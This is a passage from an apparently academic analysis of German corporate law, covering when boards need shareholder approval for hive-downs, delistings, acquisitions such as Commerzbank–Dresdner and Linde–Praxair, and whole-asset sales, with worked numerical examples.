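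In Gelatine II the partnership contributed less than a quarter of the group's pre-tax profit. The court also noted that the partnership had no special key role in the group and that the restructuring left its leases and trading relationships untouched. It did not say whether a key role could have made up for a low percentage. For example, a small unit might earn only 20 per cent of the group's profit but make the one ingredient that every other factory needs. Shareholders could at least cite Gelatine II to argue that such a role should count.

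Both conditions must be met. A transfer of 90 per cent of the business needs no vote under this doctrine if it leaves the shareholders' rights unchanged, and DGF's transfers needed none because they were too small. The court slightly blurred the distinction between the conditions by using the comparison with a change to the articles both to describe the kind of effect required and to explain why the effect has to be so large.

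### Parts of two theories

Holzmüller had based the duty on section 119(2), which critics thought was meant to protect boards, not shareholders. Most preferred to base it on an analogy to the decisions that the statutes list.

The court accepted the criticism of section 119(2), but found a problem with the analogy too. The analogy is a good way to identify suitable cases, because it focuses on measures that resemble the listed ones. But the board cannot bind the company to a listed measure without the shareholders' approval. If the court had applied the analogy consistently, a hive-down without a vote would have been void, a result it had deliberately avoided in Holzmüller.

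The judges therefore combined the two theories. They relied on section 119(2) to give a breach only internal effect, and on the analogy to identify cases by comparing them with the listed decisions. They called the combination an "open development of the law", meaning that they were adding a rule themselves and did not claim to find it in an existing provision. Lampe adds that parliament had done nothing about the problem despite two decades of academic debate.

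Lampe reports that some writers objected that a judgment does not bind in the way a statute does, and still wanted the firmer basis of an analogy. Arnold continued to prefer section 119(2), arguing that the general meeting has only the powers the Act grants it.

The court's construction is also somewhat convenient. Reasoning by analogy normally means accepting the consequences of the borrowed rule, but the court accepted the three-quarters majority and not the invalidity. The best defence of treating the unwritten duty differently is practical, because a buyer can look up whether a merger needs a vote but can hardly calculate whether a seller has crossed an unwritten threshold. The court was also at least candid that the rule was its own.

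### A majority that the articles cannot lower

When the duty applies, the resolution needs a majority of three quarters of the share capital represented at the vote. The court reasoned that a measure so close in effect to amending the articles should need the same majority as an amendment. It added that the articles cannot reduce this majority. The requirement applies even if the articles normally allow a simple majority, as DGF's did, or let the company operate through subsidiaries.

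The three-quarters requirement makes the duty much more valuable to a minority, because holders of slightly more than 25 per cent of the capital represented can block the plan. Under a simple majority, a shareholder with 55 per cent of the votes could approve every large hive-down alone, and the vote would protect the others only if that shareholder disagreed with the board. Löbbe concludes that the doctrine now protects minorities as well as dividing power between the board and the general meeting.

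The size test also matters more because the two majorities differ. A board may voluntarily ask its shareholders about a measure below the threshold, and a simple majority then protects it from liability. A measure that reaches the threshold needs three quarters. The DGF votes, at about 66 and 70 per cent, met the first requirement but not the second.

### One unit, three percentages

Esche AG, an invented manufacturer of medical devices, also owns office buildings and a small repair business. Its articles allow it to operate through subsidiaries. The board wants to move the device business into a new, wholly owned subsidiary under ordinary contracts. This is a hive-down like the one in Holzmüller, so it passes the kind test. Whether it passes the size test depends on what the board measures:

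| Yardstick | Whole company | Device business | Share | Threshold of 75 per cent | Threshold of 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €500 million | €410 million | 82 per cent | Reached | Reached |
| Pre-tax profit | €50 million | €38 million | 76 per cent | Reached | Not reached |
| Assets | €400 million | €220 million | 55 per cent | Not reached | Not reached |

The table has two thresholds because the court did not fix a percentage in either ruling. Soon after Gelatine, Lampe found commentators divided between 75 and 80 per cent. Rödl & Partner gives a range of 70 to 80 per cent. Whether Esche's pre-tax profit meets the threshold depends on which of the table's two figures is used.

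The choice of yardstick matters even more, because the device business is well short of every proposed threshold when measured by assets alone but exceeds them all when measured by revenue. In Gelatine I, even the highest of the four figures was far too low, so the court could reject the claim without deciding what happens when one figure is high enough and another is not.

Each yardstick has some merit. The traditional figure of 80 per cent probably referred to assets. Profit is closer to the financial interest that the duty protects, and the 1982 judgment had described the harbour as the more valuable part of the business in both assets and earnings. Revenue is the weakest of the three on its own, because a trading business can have very high revenue and almost no profit.

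Asset figures can also be misleading. For example, Lampe writes that selling a loss-making subsidiary with 70 per cent of a group's assets might greatly improve the group's earnings, while selling an important intangible asset might do lasting damage without changing the balance sheet. Under the German accounting rules of 2007, a company could not include intangible assets it had created itself on its balance sheet, whereas the international standards (IFRS) allowed it to if it expected future benefits from them.

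Suppose Esche's device business had €340 million of such assets. The German balance sheet would still show the business at €220 million out of €400 million, or 55 per cent. Under the international standards, it would be €560 million out of €740 million, or 76 per cent. The shareholders' position is the same in both cases, but a test based on book assets would give them a vote only under the international standards.

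This is an argument against relying on a single figure. According to Lampe, commentators broadly agreed that a board must look at all the relevant figures together, and Löbbe would add the number of employees. But nobody has said how much weight each figure should get. The simple average of Esche's three percentages is 71, but no rule requires the board to use an average. Based on the German balance sheet, Esche probably needs no vote, because nearly half the assets stay behind and only revenue clearly reaches the Holzmüller level. A court that gave more weight to profit could reasonably disagree.

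Esche's board may decide to ask the shareholders anyway. For a company near the threshold, a precautionary vote removes the legal risk only if holders of at least three quarters of the capital represented agree. If 80 per cent agree, the board has approval whether or not the duty applies. If only 70 per cent agree, the board still does not know whether it has approval, because the resolution has failed if the duty applies, but a simple majority was enough if the vote was voluntary. DGF faced the same question, though its transfers were so small that the answer was easier.

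### What else the court left open

The judges declined to list the measures that need a vote. After 2004, it was settled that the hive-down of a business or the transfer of an existing subsidiary to a lower level could require one. Whether purchases and sales could do so remained in dispute. The size test did not apply to delisting, for which the same panel had created a separate vote in 2002 on a different legal basis.

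Restructuring in stages poses another difficulty. Lampe reports that the claimant in Gelatine I argued that the transfers served a plan to turn DGF into a holding company. The court measured the subsidiary whose transfer the shareholders had voted on. This was natural in a dispute about that vote, but a board could try to exploit the approach by moving 30 per cent of the business in one year, 30 per cent in the next and the rest later, so that each step stayed below the threshold. Shareholders are protected from this only if a court adds up the steps of a single plan.

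### Between 30 and 80 per cent

The first reactions were mostly favourable, unlike those in 1982. Löbbe expected companies to stop holding precautionary votes on measures clearly below 80 per cent. Lampe welcomed the time and money that companies would save, since a board in an international market often has to act quickly. Henze observed that Gelatine had made many clever ideas in the literature obsolete.

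Most companies did gain certainty. Before 2004, a board that wanted to move 20, 35 or 45 per cent of its business had to choose between competing theories. It can now act without a vote. Companies above or close to the threshold gained less. Löbbe thought a board might still sensibly ask shareholders about a smaller measure to protect itself from liability, particularly because parliament was then planning to make it easier to sue board members. Academic interest also continued. Böffel counted 122 sources on the doctrine in a 2013 commentary that discussed it in only 16 pages.

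This certainty meant that shareholders lost votes they might otherwise have had. The court decided only that 30 per cent was far too little, but a board that moves 60 per cent of the business can now argue with some confidence that it has not reached the scale of Holzmüller. Suppose a company worth €100 million moves a business worth €60 million into a subsidiary. The subsidiary later issues new shares to an outsider, who pays €15 million and ends up with a third of the subsidiary. The subsidiary is then worth €75 million and the outsider's third is worth €25 million, so the parent has lost €10 million, or a tenth of its value. The parent's board may be liable for such a bad deal, but its shareholders probably had no vote on the transfer that made it possible.

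Such losses grow gradually with the size of the business, but the right to vote arises all at once near the threshold. The legal route also matters, as it did for Birke AG. Under the Transformation Act's division procedure, shareholders would get a vote even on a business far smaller than this one, but a board can avoid that procedure by using ordinary contracts.

The court could have set a lower threshold without losing certainty. A rule requiring a vote whenever a business accounted for more than half of the assets would have been both clearer than Gelatine and more protective. A high threshold does add some certainty, because fewer companies ever move a business that is close to it, so fewer boards have to worry about how to measure it. But the court set the threshold high mainly because of how it saw its own role. The Act leaves management to the board, and parliament had not changed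 that, so the judges wanted their exception to remain rare. This is a respectable reason for caution, but it leaves the minority without this protection when a company moves 60 per cent of its business.

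## Delisting, 2002 to 2015: a duty created, withdrawn and replaced by statute

Section 119(1) of the Stock Corporation Act does not mention delisting, the withdrawal of a company's shares from the stock exchange, but in 2002 the Federal Court of Justice required a shareholder vote on it. The same panel of the court dropped the requirement in 2013, and in 2015 parliament passed a rule that protects shareholders without a vote.

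A company that delists leaves the regulated market, where public authorities supervise trading and companies have extra duties to publish information. Its shares remain valid, and their owners may still sell them. But the shares may no longer trade on any exchange, or may trade only on the over-the-counter market (Freiverkehr), which the exchanges run under private-law rules. A move from the regulated market to the Freiverkehr is called a downlisting.

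### Macrotron: a vote and a way out

On 25 November 2002, in the Macrotron AG case (II ZR 133/01), the court held that a management board needs the general meeting's approval before it applies to leave the exchange completely. A simple majority was enough, and the decision needed no special justification. But the company or its large shareholder also had to offer to buy out the minority at the full value of their shares, and the minority could ask a court to review the price.

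Most legal writers had already favoured a vote. Spindler and Klöhn write in *Delisting einer börsennotierten Aktiengesellschaft* that the surprise was the offer, which both lower courts had rejected. They describe the ruling as choosing "exit" over "voice", meaning that shareholders who dislike the decision get little power to stop it but can leave at a fair price.

The court did not rely on Holzmüller. After a delisting, the company owns the same businesses and its shareholders vote on the same matters, so there is no mediatisation. Delisting would therefore have failed the "kind" test that the panel set out in Gelatine two years later.

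Instead, the court relied on the protection of property in Article 14 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. It treated the ability to sell a share on the exchange at any time as part of what the shareholder owns. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 11 July 2012* (2012), the panel later explained that its practical concern was for small shareholders of a delisted company. They would have to look for buyers themselves, for instance through newspaper advertisements, and would soon end up dealing with the majority shareholder, who could push the price down.

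Spindler and Klöhn argued that if serious financial harm to small shareholders is enough to require an offer, the duty is hard to confine to delisting. An energy supplier's decision to give up nuclear power, for example, may harm them just as much. They also found it unclear who had to pay. A company may buy back only a limited number of its own shares, so the large shareholder sometimes had to make the offer instead, but no statute contained such an alternative duty or even the term "large shareholder".

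### The constitutional basis falls away

Two complaints about delisting reached the Constitutional Court from opposite sides. In the first case, M. AG, which had sold its main business, left the exchange in 2004, and its majority shareholder offered the other shareholders €1.70 a share. Some of them asked a court to set a higher price, and the majority shareholder objected that judges had invented this procedure without a statute.

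The second complaint came from a minority shareholder of L. KGaA who wanted the protection of Macrotron and had not received it. In 2006 the company had moved, without a vote or an offer, from the regulated market in Munich to m:access, an over-the-counter segment with stricter rules than usual.

The Federal Constitutional Court rejected both complaints. It held that the constitution protects a shareholder's membership rights, financial rights and legal freedom to sell the share. It treated the ease of finding a buyer as only a market opportunity, like the extra demand when a share joins an index. Because shareholders have no right to a listing and owe nothing when one makes their shares more valuable, they bear the risk that the company will give up the listing.

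This removed the reason for Macrotron, but civil courts could still require an offer by analogy with statutes that require one in similar situations, such as certain mergers. The judges called this analogy "permissible, but not required under the constitution" and left the civil courts to decide whether to keep it. Neither complaint had challenged the vote.

The court left open whether a large fall in share prices could change its answer, because nobody had shown that prices normally fell. The German Equities Institute, an industry body, told the court it had counted 28 ordinary delistings since 2003. In its study of Frankfurt companies that delisted between 2001 and 2009, it found only nine cases similar to M. AG's, and no general pattern in their prices.

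### Frosta: back to the closed list

On 8 October 2013 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) stopped requiring either the vote or the offer. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Beschluss II ZB 26/12* (2013) concerned Frosta, a frozen-food company. Its management board, with the supervisory board's consent, had moved the shares from the regulated market in Berlin to the Entry Standard, an over-the-counter segment in Frankfurt. The company announced the move on 11 February 2011, and it took effect five days later. Shareholders who wanted a cash payment lost in both Bremen courts and at the Federal Court.

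The constitution no longer required an offer, and the court found nothing in ordinary company law that did. A delisting leaves the company's internal structure unchanged and does not weaken the shareholders' position as mediatisation does. Some writers had compared it to a change of legal form, after which dissenting shareholders can usually demand cash. The court rejected the comparison because an exchange can also delist a company on its own initiative, for example when hardly anyone trades the shares, whereas the law has no rules for a forced change of form. Delisting was not among the decisions in section 119(1) either, so the board could decide on it without a vote.

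The Bundesgerichtshof also cited earlier inaction as evidence that parliament had not adopted a general rule that delisting requires an offer. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, had asked for delisting to be added to the statute on court review of buy-out prices, but the government had refused because the academic debate was still going on. The Federal Constitutional Court had taken parliament's failure to reverse Macrotron as a sign that the judges had not overstepped their powers, but parliament's inaction is weak evidence for either view.

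The legal scholar Wackerbarth made a case for a vote that did not depend on property. He argued that some rules for listed companies restrain the board, including rules on its pay and a longer period of liability, so a board that delists the company loosens the rules it works under. The court answered that a decision can remain within the board's powers even if it also benefits the board, and that the supervisory board is meant to provide the check. This answer is less convincing than the others, because the supervisory board can veto a delisting only if delisting is one of the transactions reserved for its approval.

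The panel could probably have dismissed the claim on narrower grounds. It had told the Constitutional Court that Macrotron did not cover a move to a private-law market where small shareholders could trade in a similar way. Frosta's shares had arguably moved to such a market.

Macrotron was easier to undermine than Holzmüller because the Federal Court had based it on the constitution, which the Federal Constitutional Court has the final authority to interpret. When the Constitutional Court disagreed, the duty needed a new justification. The practical concern about small shareholders remained, but the Federal Court no longer thought company law had to address it.

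### More delistings, and lower prices

Within weeks of the decision, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2013) predicted that delistings would become more frequent. Doumet, Limbach and Theissen (2015), in *Ich bin dann mal weg*, counted 61 delisting announcements from the ruling to the end of May 2015, a period of less than 20 months. They compared this with the 11 that an investors' association recorded for 2012, though the two counts may use different definitions.

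Doumet and colleagues also tested the view that prices do not normally fall, using an event study. This method compares a share's actual return around an announcement with the return expected from its usual relationship to the market. They estimated that relationship over the 200 trading days ending 21 trading days before the announcement.

Only 41 of the 61 announcements came from companies on the regulated market. The researchers excluded ten insolvent companies, three that published other important news at the same time, two that made a voluntary buy-out offer and two without price data. This left 24 companies:

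| Type of announcement | Companies | Average return beyond the expected, over three trading days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | −5.8 per cent |
| Downlisting | 8 | +0.2 per cent (not statistically significant) |
| Complete delisting (calculated from the other rows) | 16 | about −8.8 per cent |

The return was negative for 19 of the 24 companies, and on average prices did not recover over the following weeks. The study's headline figure of 6 per cent includes the downlistings, so it understates the loss from a complete delisting.

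The sample is small, and investors may partly have been reacting to what a delisting suggested about the company's prospects or its majority shareholder's plans. But one might expect a downlisting to send a similar signal, and the shares of downlisted companies did not fall significantly. They did become more expensive to trade, with the estimated gap between buying and selling prices rising from about 2 per cent to more than 5 per cent.

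Doumet and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier evidence. The Equities Institute's data covered 2001 to 2009, and for most of that time shareholders could expect a buy-out offer, which would have supported the price. The article that the Federal Court cited in Frosta used the same data. The court therefore relied partly on prices from years when an offer was compulsory to conclude that shareholders did not need one.

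In Frosta, the court had also pointed to exchange rules, such as Frankfurt's, that can delay a delisting by up to six months to give shareholders time to sell. They cannot sell at the old price, however, because share prices fell mainly on the day of the announcement and the day after.

### What a vote could not have prevented

A vote would have prevented few of these losses. In 16 of the 24 companies, one shareholder held at least 75 per cent of the votes and could alone have met the three-quarters requirement from Gelatine. In two more, one shareholder held a majority and could alone have passed a simple-majority resolution. For this reason, Doumet and colleagues urged parliament to consider a right to compensation but saw no need for a vote to protect the minority.

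Delisting can benefit a large shareholder at a small shareholder's expense. One survey found that a listing directly costs a company about €234,000 a year. A shareholder with 80 per cent who never intends to sell bears about €187,000 of that and gains little from the listing. If the company delists and the shares fall by 8.8 per cent, a small shareholder with €10,000 invested loses €880. The large shareholder would outvote the small one at a general meeting, but a buy-out at the price before the fall would compensate the small shareholder for the loss.

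A vote mainly protects shareholders as a group from a board that acts without them, whereas a fair exit price protects the minority from the majority. In Holzmüller, the board had reduced all the shareholders' influence over the port. A payment would have let R leave the company but would not have given him back his say. When shares are delisted, their holders keep their say but lose money or an easy way to sell, and cash can largely compensate for that.

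### The statutory offer

In November 2015 parliament amended section 39 of the Stock Exchange Act (Börsengesetz). A company could now leave the regulated market only after a bidder, usually the company itself or its main shareholder, had published an unconditional cash offer for all the shares. No offer was needed if the shares remained on another regulated market with comparable protection. The bidder had to pay at least the weighted average exchange price of the previous six months, so a fall in the share price after the announcement did not reduce the offer. In some cases, such as when the shares had rarely traded, a valuation of the business replaced the average price.

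The amendment did not bring back the shareholder vote, and the list in section 119(1), as amended to February 2026, still does not include delisting. Parliament also made the offer compulsory for downlistings like Frosta's, although the price study suggested this was unnecessary.

Morell, in *Gefahr erkannt, Gefahr gebannt*, defends the offer as efficient. Delisting affects the main shareholder and the minority differently, and they cannot negotiate a solution because they have unequal information and the minority is hard to coordinate. The choice of price is more debatable. Shortly before the amendment, Doumet and colleagues warned that if compensation depends on the exchange price, the main shareholder can wait until the shares are cheap.

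### Whether the court should have kept the duty

There is a good case that the Federal Court should have kept the buyout offer requirement in 2013. The Constitutional Court had expressly allowed it, and the evidence that shareholders did not need it was poor. Until parliament acted, shareholders had neither a vote nor a right to be bought out. By September 2015, Doumet and colleagues feared that most of the companies likely to delist had already done so.

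The opposing view is that a legislature sets such terms better. Macrotron had left open who owed the offer. The Federal Constitutional Court allowed the analogy but noted that none of the statutes behind it matched a delisting in every respect. Parliament could specify the price, the exceptions and the reference period, and companies could read the conditions before they applied to delist. A court can settle such details only case by case, at the parties' expense.

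Although the later statute was clearer than Macrotron, the court did not have to withdraw the offer before that statute existed. It could have dismissed the Frosta claim on the narrower ground and kept the offer for complete delistings, where the later losses occurred. But parliament had not legislated on the matter while Macrotron was in force, and did so about two years after the court withdrew the protection. The case for keeping the vote was weaker, since the majority shareholder would have decided the result in most of these companies.

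## Purchases, mergers and complete sales: where courts refused to extend the duty

At the end of August 2008 Commerzbank, one of Germany's largest banks, announced that it would buy its rival Dresdner Bank for several billion euros. Its shareholders did not get a vote. In Holzmüller and Gelatine, a board had moved businesses that the company already owned. When Commerzbank shareholders sued, the courts had to decide whether the unwritten approval duty also covers buying a business from outside.

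### Commerzbank and Dresdner Bank

The board planned to buy all of Dresdner's shares in several steps and then merge Dresdner into Commerzbank. The Transformation Act has a simplified procedure for merging a wholly owned subsidiary into its parent, and this procedure normally requires no vote by the parent's shareholders. The board carried out the plan without asking the general meeting. According to Hengeler Mueller (2010), the law firm that represented Commerzbank, the shareholders then challenged resolutions of the bank's 2009 general meeting.

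The Frankfurt regional court sided with them at the end of 2009. Böffel summarises the ruling as requiring shareholder approval for a purchase that substantially changes the structure of the enterprise, in particular by massively increasing its debt. Nobody disputed that Commerzbank's debt had risen in this way. The court required a vote even though the deal affected less than the 75 to 80 per cent of assets that lawyers usually derive from Gelatine as the threshold.

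The Frankfurt appeal court overturned this ruling on 7 December 2010. It held that buying a holding is a management decision, whatever the size of the stake, as long as the articles generally allow the company to buy holdings. In principle this applies even if the price is several billion euros.

In Holzmüller, a general permission in the articles was not enough. The two rulings are consistent only if a purchase does not take influence away from shareholders the way a hive-down does.

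By emphasizing debt, the regional court had avoided this question. Debt can hurt shareholders, because lenders get their interest before shareholders get a dividend. But Gelatine requires an effect on membership rights as well as on financial interests, and a loan doesn't change shareholders' voting rights. If heavy borrowing were enough, a board might also need approval to build a factory on credit. Böffel, who would like shareholders to vote on some purchases, rejects the debt criterion for a similar reason. He asks which board decisions would still fall outside the duty if courts could ignore even the size test.

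### What the Federal Court decided in 2012

The appeal court had not given the shareholders leave to appeal further. They complained to the Federal Court of Justice, which rejected the complaint in 2012. The appeal judgment in Commerzbank's favour therefore became final.

The order did not lay down a general rule on purchases. Leave to appeal depends on whether a case raises a question that the Federal Court needs to settle, and a court that refuses leave does not adopt the lower court's reasons. Böffel describes the order as confirming the result. Rödl & Partner, in its 2024 overview, lists purchases among the cases the Federal Court has not yet decided, and advises boards to examine each one. Rödl's reading is safer for a board. The board can cite a final judgment from an appeal court in its favour, but no Federal Court judgment establishes that a purchase can never require a vote, or that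 a general clause in the articles is always enough.

Challenging a resolution is also an uncertain way to find out whether a board needed shareholder approval. Unhappy shareholders often challenge the board's discharge, but Binder (2020), in *BB-Rechtsprechungsreport zur Hauptversammlung 2018/2019*, notes that such a challenge requires a serious breach of the law. A board that acted while the law was unsettled can therefore keep its discharge without any court deciding whether it should have asked shareholders. The Frankfurt appeal court reasoned similarly in 2013, in a case about an agreement to combine two companies.

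### Whether a purchase takes influence away

Böffel argues that buying control of another business mediatises the shareholders' rights just as a hive-down does, but he limits the argument to cash purchases. The usual reply is that the buyer loses nothing, because it exchanges money for shares of the same value, which leaves its balance sheet total unchanged, and gains a business with customers, brands and market share. In a hive-down, by contrast, the parent gives up most of its own operations.

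Böffel answers that money is part of a business too. A company needs cash as well as machines to survive, and it can no longer use cash in its own operations once it has spent it on a shareholding. That is true, but it doesn't show that shareholders have lost a right. The board could already decide how to spend the cash, but shareholders had direct votes affecting the business that a hive-down moves.

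His argument about profits is stronger. Under section 58(2), the management and supervisory boards may normally put up to half of the year's profit into reserves, and the shareholders decide what happens to the rest. The limit applies only to the company's own profit, so the parent's board can let a subsidiary keep all of its earnings.

Böffel imagines a parent and a subsidiary that each earn €50,000. If the parent ran both businesses itself, its shareholders could decide on at least €50,000 of the total. If the subsidiary keeps three-quarters of its profit, it pays only €12,500 to the parent, and Böffel calculates that the shareholders can then decide on €37,500. The figure can be lower still, because the parent's boards may also put half of the €12,500 into reserves:

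| Situation | Profit of the parent | Minimum on which its shareholders decide |
|---|---|---|
| The parent before the purchase, with one business | €50,000 | €25,000 |
| After the purchase, if the subsidiary pays nothing | €50,000 | €25,000 |
| After the purchase, if the subsidiary pays a quarter of its profit | €62,500 | €31,250 |
| The parent runs both businesses itself | €100,000 | €50,000 |

The table leaves out any interest the parent earned on its cash before the purchase. A hive-down moves the shareholders from the last row to the second or third, so they lose control of up to €25,000. A cash purchase starts from the first row and, apart from the lost interest, leaves the shareholders no worse off. Böffel compares the purchase with a situation these shareholders were never in, where the parent already owned both businesses directly.

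The result changes if the parent borrows the purchase price. Suppose it borrows €500,000 at 4 per cent to buy the subsidiary. Interest of €20,000 a year reduces the parent's own profit to €30,000. If the subsidiary pays the parent nothing, the shareholders can be sure of deciding on only €15,000, compared with €25,000 before the deal. The board has then used the parent's earnings to pay for a business whose profits it can withhold from the shareholders. The regional court was therefore right that debt can matter, although its reasoning would have been stronger if it had connected the debt with the shareholders' decision on profits.

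Opponents object that this depends on what the board later does with the subsidiary's earnings. Böffel replies that the Federal Court did not wait for the harm to occur in the hive-down cases, and that commentators cite evidence of group boards retaining profits in subsidiaries. Some writers would instead apply the limit in section 58(2) to the profits of the whole group. Böffel rejects this because the provision refers only to the company's own profit, and because parliament expressly declined to extend it to groups when it reformed the accounting rules.

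The argument about new shares has the same weakness as the one about profits. After a purchase, as after a hive-down, the parent's board can let outsiders rather than the parent buy new shares in the subsidiary. Böffel sees this as a loss of control, because the parent's shareholders would have had to approve such a step in their own company by a three-quarters majority. But Commerzbank's shareholders had no right to new Dresdner shares before the purchase either. They did have an interest in the money that paid for Dresdner, and issuing new shares cheaply to outsiders could reduce the value of Commerzbank's stake.

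Under Böffel's theory, the Commerzbank board did not have to ask its shareholders for approval. Any mediatisation ended when Dresdner merged into Commerzbank, because Dresdner's business then belonged directly to the company in which the shareholders voted. The deal was also too small to meet Böffel's strict size test. He disagrees with the appeal court's reasons, but his theory leads to the same result.

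If courts did apply the duty to purchases, they would have to decide how to measure them. A company with assets of €1 billion that borrows €800 million to buy a competitor spends the equivalent of 80 per cent of its pre-deal assets. After the deal, the new holding makes up 44 per cent of its €1.8 billion in assets. The company would need a shareholder vote under the first method but not under the second.

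They would also have to decide whether it matters what the company buys. Rödl & Partner writes that it can make no difference whether a company buys shares or the assets of a business. That makes sense if the concern is the amount of money at stake. But the difference matters a great deal if the concern is mediatisation, because a factory the company buys directly has no subsidiary between it and the shareholders.

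### Selling a holding

In its Hofbräu order of 20 November 2006, the Federal Court had already seen no need for a shareholder vote on the sale of a holding. A sale ends the shareholders' influence over the business but does not transfer it to the board. The company receives the proceeds, and any profit on the sale counts towards the profit on which the shareholders vote.

The Munich appeal court (OLG München) expressed similar doubts in *Feststellungsinteresse an einer Klage auf Feststellung eines Zustimmungserfordernisses der Hauptversammlung* (2020), where it left open whether the unwritten duty covers ordinary sales at all. Rödl & Partner is more cautious, warning that selling even a small stake in a subsidiary may mediatise the shareholders' rights if the buyer obtains extensive powers in a shareholders' agreement. For example, an investor with 10 per cent might obtain a veto over the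 subsidiary's dividends, so the parent's board could no longer pass those profits up on its own.

If neither sales nor purchases need a shareholder vote, a board can achieve the result of a hive-down without holding one. It can sell a factory to another company and then buy shares in that company, so that the factory ends up in a subsidiary. Böffel cites this possibility as a reason to include purchases in the duty. That seems broader than necessary. A court could treat the two steps as one hive-down if they belonged to a single plan, without extending the duty to other purchases.

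### Linde and Praxair

In 2016 the German gas company Linde AG and its American competitor Praxair announced a merger of equals. Bloomberg's *Linde Board Agrees to $35 Billion Gases Tie-Up With Praxair* (2017) reported that the merger would create the world's largest supplier of industrial gases. German trade unions opposed it because they feared job losses. Linde's supervisory board approved the deal without its chairman needing to use his second vote.

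The companies became subsidiaries of a new holding company, Linde plc, rather than merging directly. Linde plc offered Linde AG's shareholders its own shares in exchange for theirs. The companies agreed the terms in a business combination agreement, a contract that sets out the steps of a merger and what each side must do until it is complete.

Before the agreement was final, four shareholders asked Linde to put it to a vote at the general meeting of 10 May 2017. If there was no agreement by then, they wanted the meeting to make any later one conditional on shareholder consent. Linde refused, but set aside time at the meeting for a debate. It signed the agreement on 1 June. Shareholders who together held 11,167 shares later asked the Munich regional court to declare that the agreement had needed the general meeting's approval.

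They called the effect "mediatisation upwards". Linde AG became a subsidiary, and its new parent gained control over its profits, capital and articles. The shareholders who exchanged their shares now voted in Linde plc, whose management decided how to vote in Linde AG. In that respect, they were in much the same position as the shareholders of the timber company after it moved its port.

The regional court dismissed the claim on 20 December 2018. According to Binder, it found no mediatisation because nobody had imposed the change on the shareholders, who each decided whether to accept the offer. The court thought this gave them more power than a vote on the agreement, which would have had no effect on outsiders. The deal changed who owned Linde AG but not the company's own structure, and German law does not let a company's shareholders vote on whether another enterprise may take control of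 it. Shareholders who stayed had the Stock Corporation Act's protection for minorities in controlled companies. The court added that a vote would conflict with the takeover statute, which has its own system for protecting minorities and requires a general meeting only in special situations.

The claimants also argued that the contract was a hidden control agreement, which would have needed a vote under section 293. The court replied that nothing in the contract allowed Linde plc to impose its will on Linde AG at any time. It also rejected the claimants' argument that Linde AG had to change its articles before it could become part of another group.

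The point about individual choice is persuasive but incomplete, because a shareholder who dislikes a combination may still accept the offer to avoid being left in a minority under a new parent. A vote would let the same shareholder oppose the deal without that risk. At Linde, the risk was smaller in the first acceptance period, because the agreement allowed the companies to withdraw if too few shareholders accepted. When that period ended on 7 November 2017, 75.7 per cent had accepted.

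Acceptances had reached 92.05 per cent when a further acceptance period ended on 24 November. OLG München acknowledged that shareholders who accepted in this second period were under pressure, since Linde plc already had its three-quarters majority. It regarded the earlier acceptances as voluntary and treated them as implied approval of the combination. Those who accepted earlier held more than three-quarters of the total capital, which was more support than a formal resolution would have needed, since a resolution requires only three-quarters of the capital represented at the meeting.

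On 14 October 2020 the Munich appeal court dismissed the Linde lawsuit as inadmissible because a declaration would no longer have helped the claimants. It did not decide whether the board should have asked shareholders for approval. Everyone accepted that the agreement was valid, and the companies had completed the combination in October 2018. Shareholders had granted the board its discharge with more than 98 per cent of the votes. The new parent had bought out the remaining minority for €189.46 a share, and the claimants could contest that price in a separate procedure.

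The judges also doubted that the board owed damages, even if it had breached the duty. Most legal writers thought such an agreement needed no vote, and the board had taken detailed legal advice, so it was hard to blame the board for not asking shareholders. The judges had no doubt that a general meeting would have approved the deal. The investors' association that supported the lawsuit had welcomed the combination and objected only to the procedure. The share price had been between €116 and €140 after a fall in 2015, and it had risen to €191 by the last day of the offer.

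These remarks show a weakness in a duty that has only internal effect. The threat of damages is supposed to make the board ask the shareholders, but it deters less when the duty is uncertain, because a board that takes good advice on an unsettled question may owe nothing even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

The Federal Court rejected the shareholders' final appeal on 15 February 2022, according to Hengeler Mueller, which represented Linde. The regional court's judgment is therefore still the only one in the case to decide whether the agreement needed a vote.

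### When a company sells everything

Shareholders have much stronger protection under section 179a, which makes a contract to transfer all of a stock corporation's assets invalid without their vote. OLG München explains that if the parties have already carried out such a contract, each can demand back what it gave.

The Linde claimants also tried to use this rule. Competition authorities had cleared the combination only after some businesses were sold, which the claimants said reduced revenue by 9 per cent and operating profit by 19 per cent. The court replied that even taken together, the sales fell far short of the whole company, and that Linde could still pursue the purpose in its articles.

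For other types of company, the Federal Court has refused to apply section 179a three times:

- On 8 January 2019 it refused for the GmbH.
- On 15 February 2022, the day on which the Linde litigation ended, it refused for the limited partnership (II ZR 235/20). In this form, at least one partner has unlimited liability and the others risk only a fixed amount.
- On 8 July 2025 it refused for limited partnerships that raise money from many investors (II ZR 137/23), according to CMS Hasche Sigle's *Update BGH-Rechtsprechung zum Gesellschaftsrecht* (2025).

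According to the headnotes of the 2019 judgment, which FPS reproduces, a GmbH's transfer of all its assets is still a particularly significant transaction. The managing director must obtain a shareholder resolution for it even if the articles do not mention one. Similarly, the managing partner of a partnership needs the other partners' consent for exceptional transactions.

If the managing director ignores the duty, the contract is normally still valid. But if the buyer knows that the managing director is abusing the power to represent the company, or if the abuse must be obvious to the buyer, the buyer cannot rely on the signature and the company can refuse to perform.

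There is good reason to treat a GmbH differently from a stock corporation, because its shareholders can give the managing director instructions and so have less need of a rule that invalidates contracts. This reason hardly applies to a partnership with hundreds of investors who, like the shareholders of a stock corporation, may know little about the business and have no practical way to direct it. The Federal Court gave considerable weight to protecting buyers when it refused to apply section 179a even to such a partnership.

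### Who bears the risk

Eiche GmbH, an invented company, owns a warehouse worth €8 million and nothing else. Its managing director sells the warehouse for €6 million without asking the shareholders. The loss falls on different people depending on which rule applies:

| Rule | What happens to the sale | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Section 179a, if it applied to the GmbH | Invalid without the shareholders' approval | The buyer, even one who had no reason for suspicion |
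| A purely internal duty, as in Holzmüller | Valid | The company, which loses €2 million and can try to recover it from the managing director |
| An internal duty with an exception for abuse, as the Federal Court decided in 2019 | Valid unless the buyer knew of the abuse or it must have been obvious | The company if the buyer acted in good faith, otherwise the buyer |

Under the first rule, the buyer has to find out whether the warehouse is all that Eiche owns. This may be difficult because the land register does not list a seller's other assets. If the sale fails, the buyer gets the price back but may already have paid for a loan, a move and repairs. The second rule spares the buyer this work but protects even a buyer who helped the managing director deceive the shareholders.

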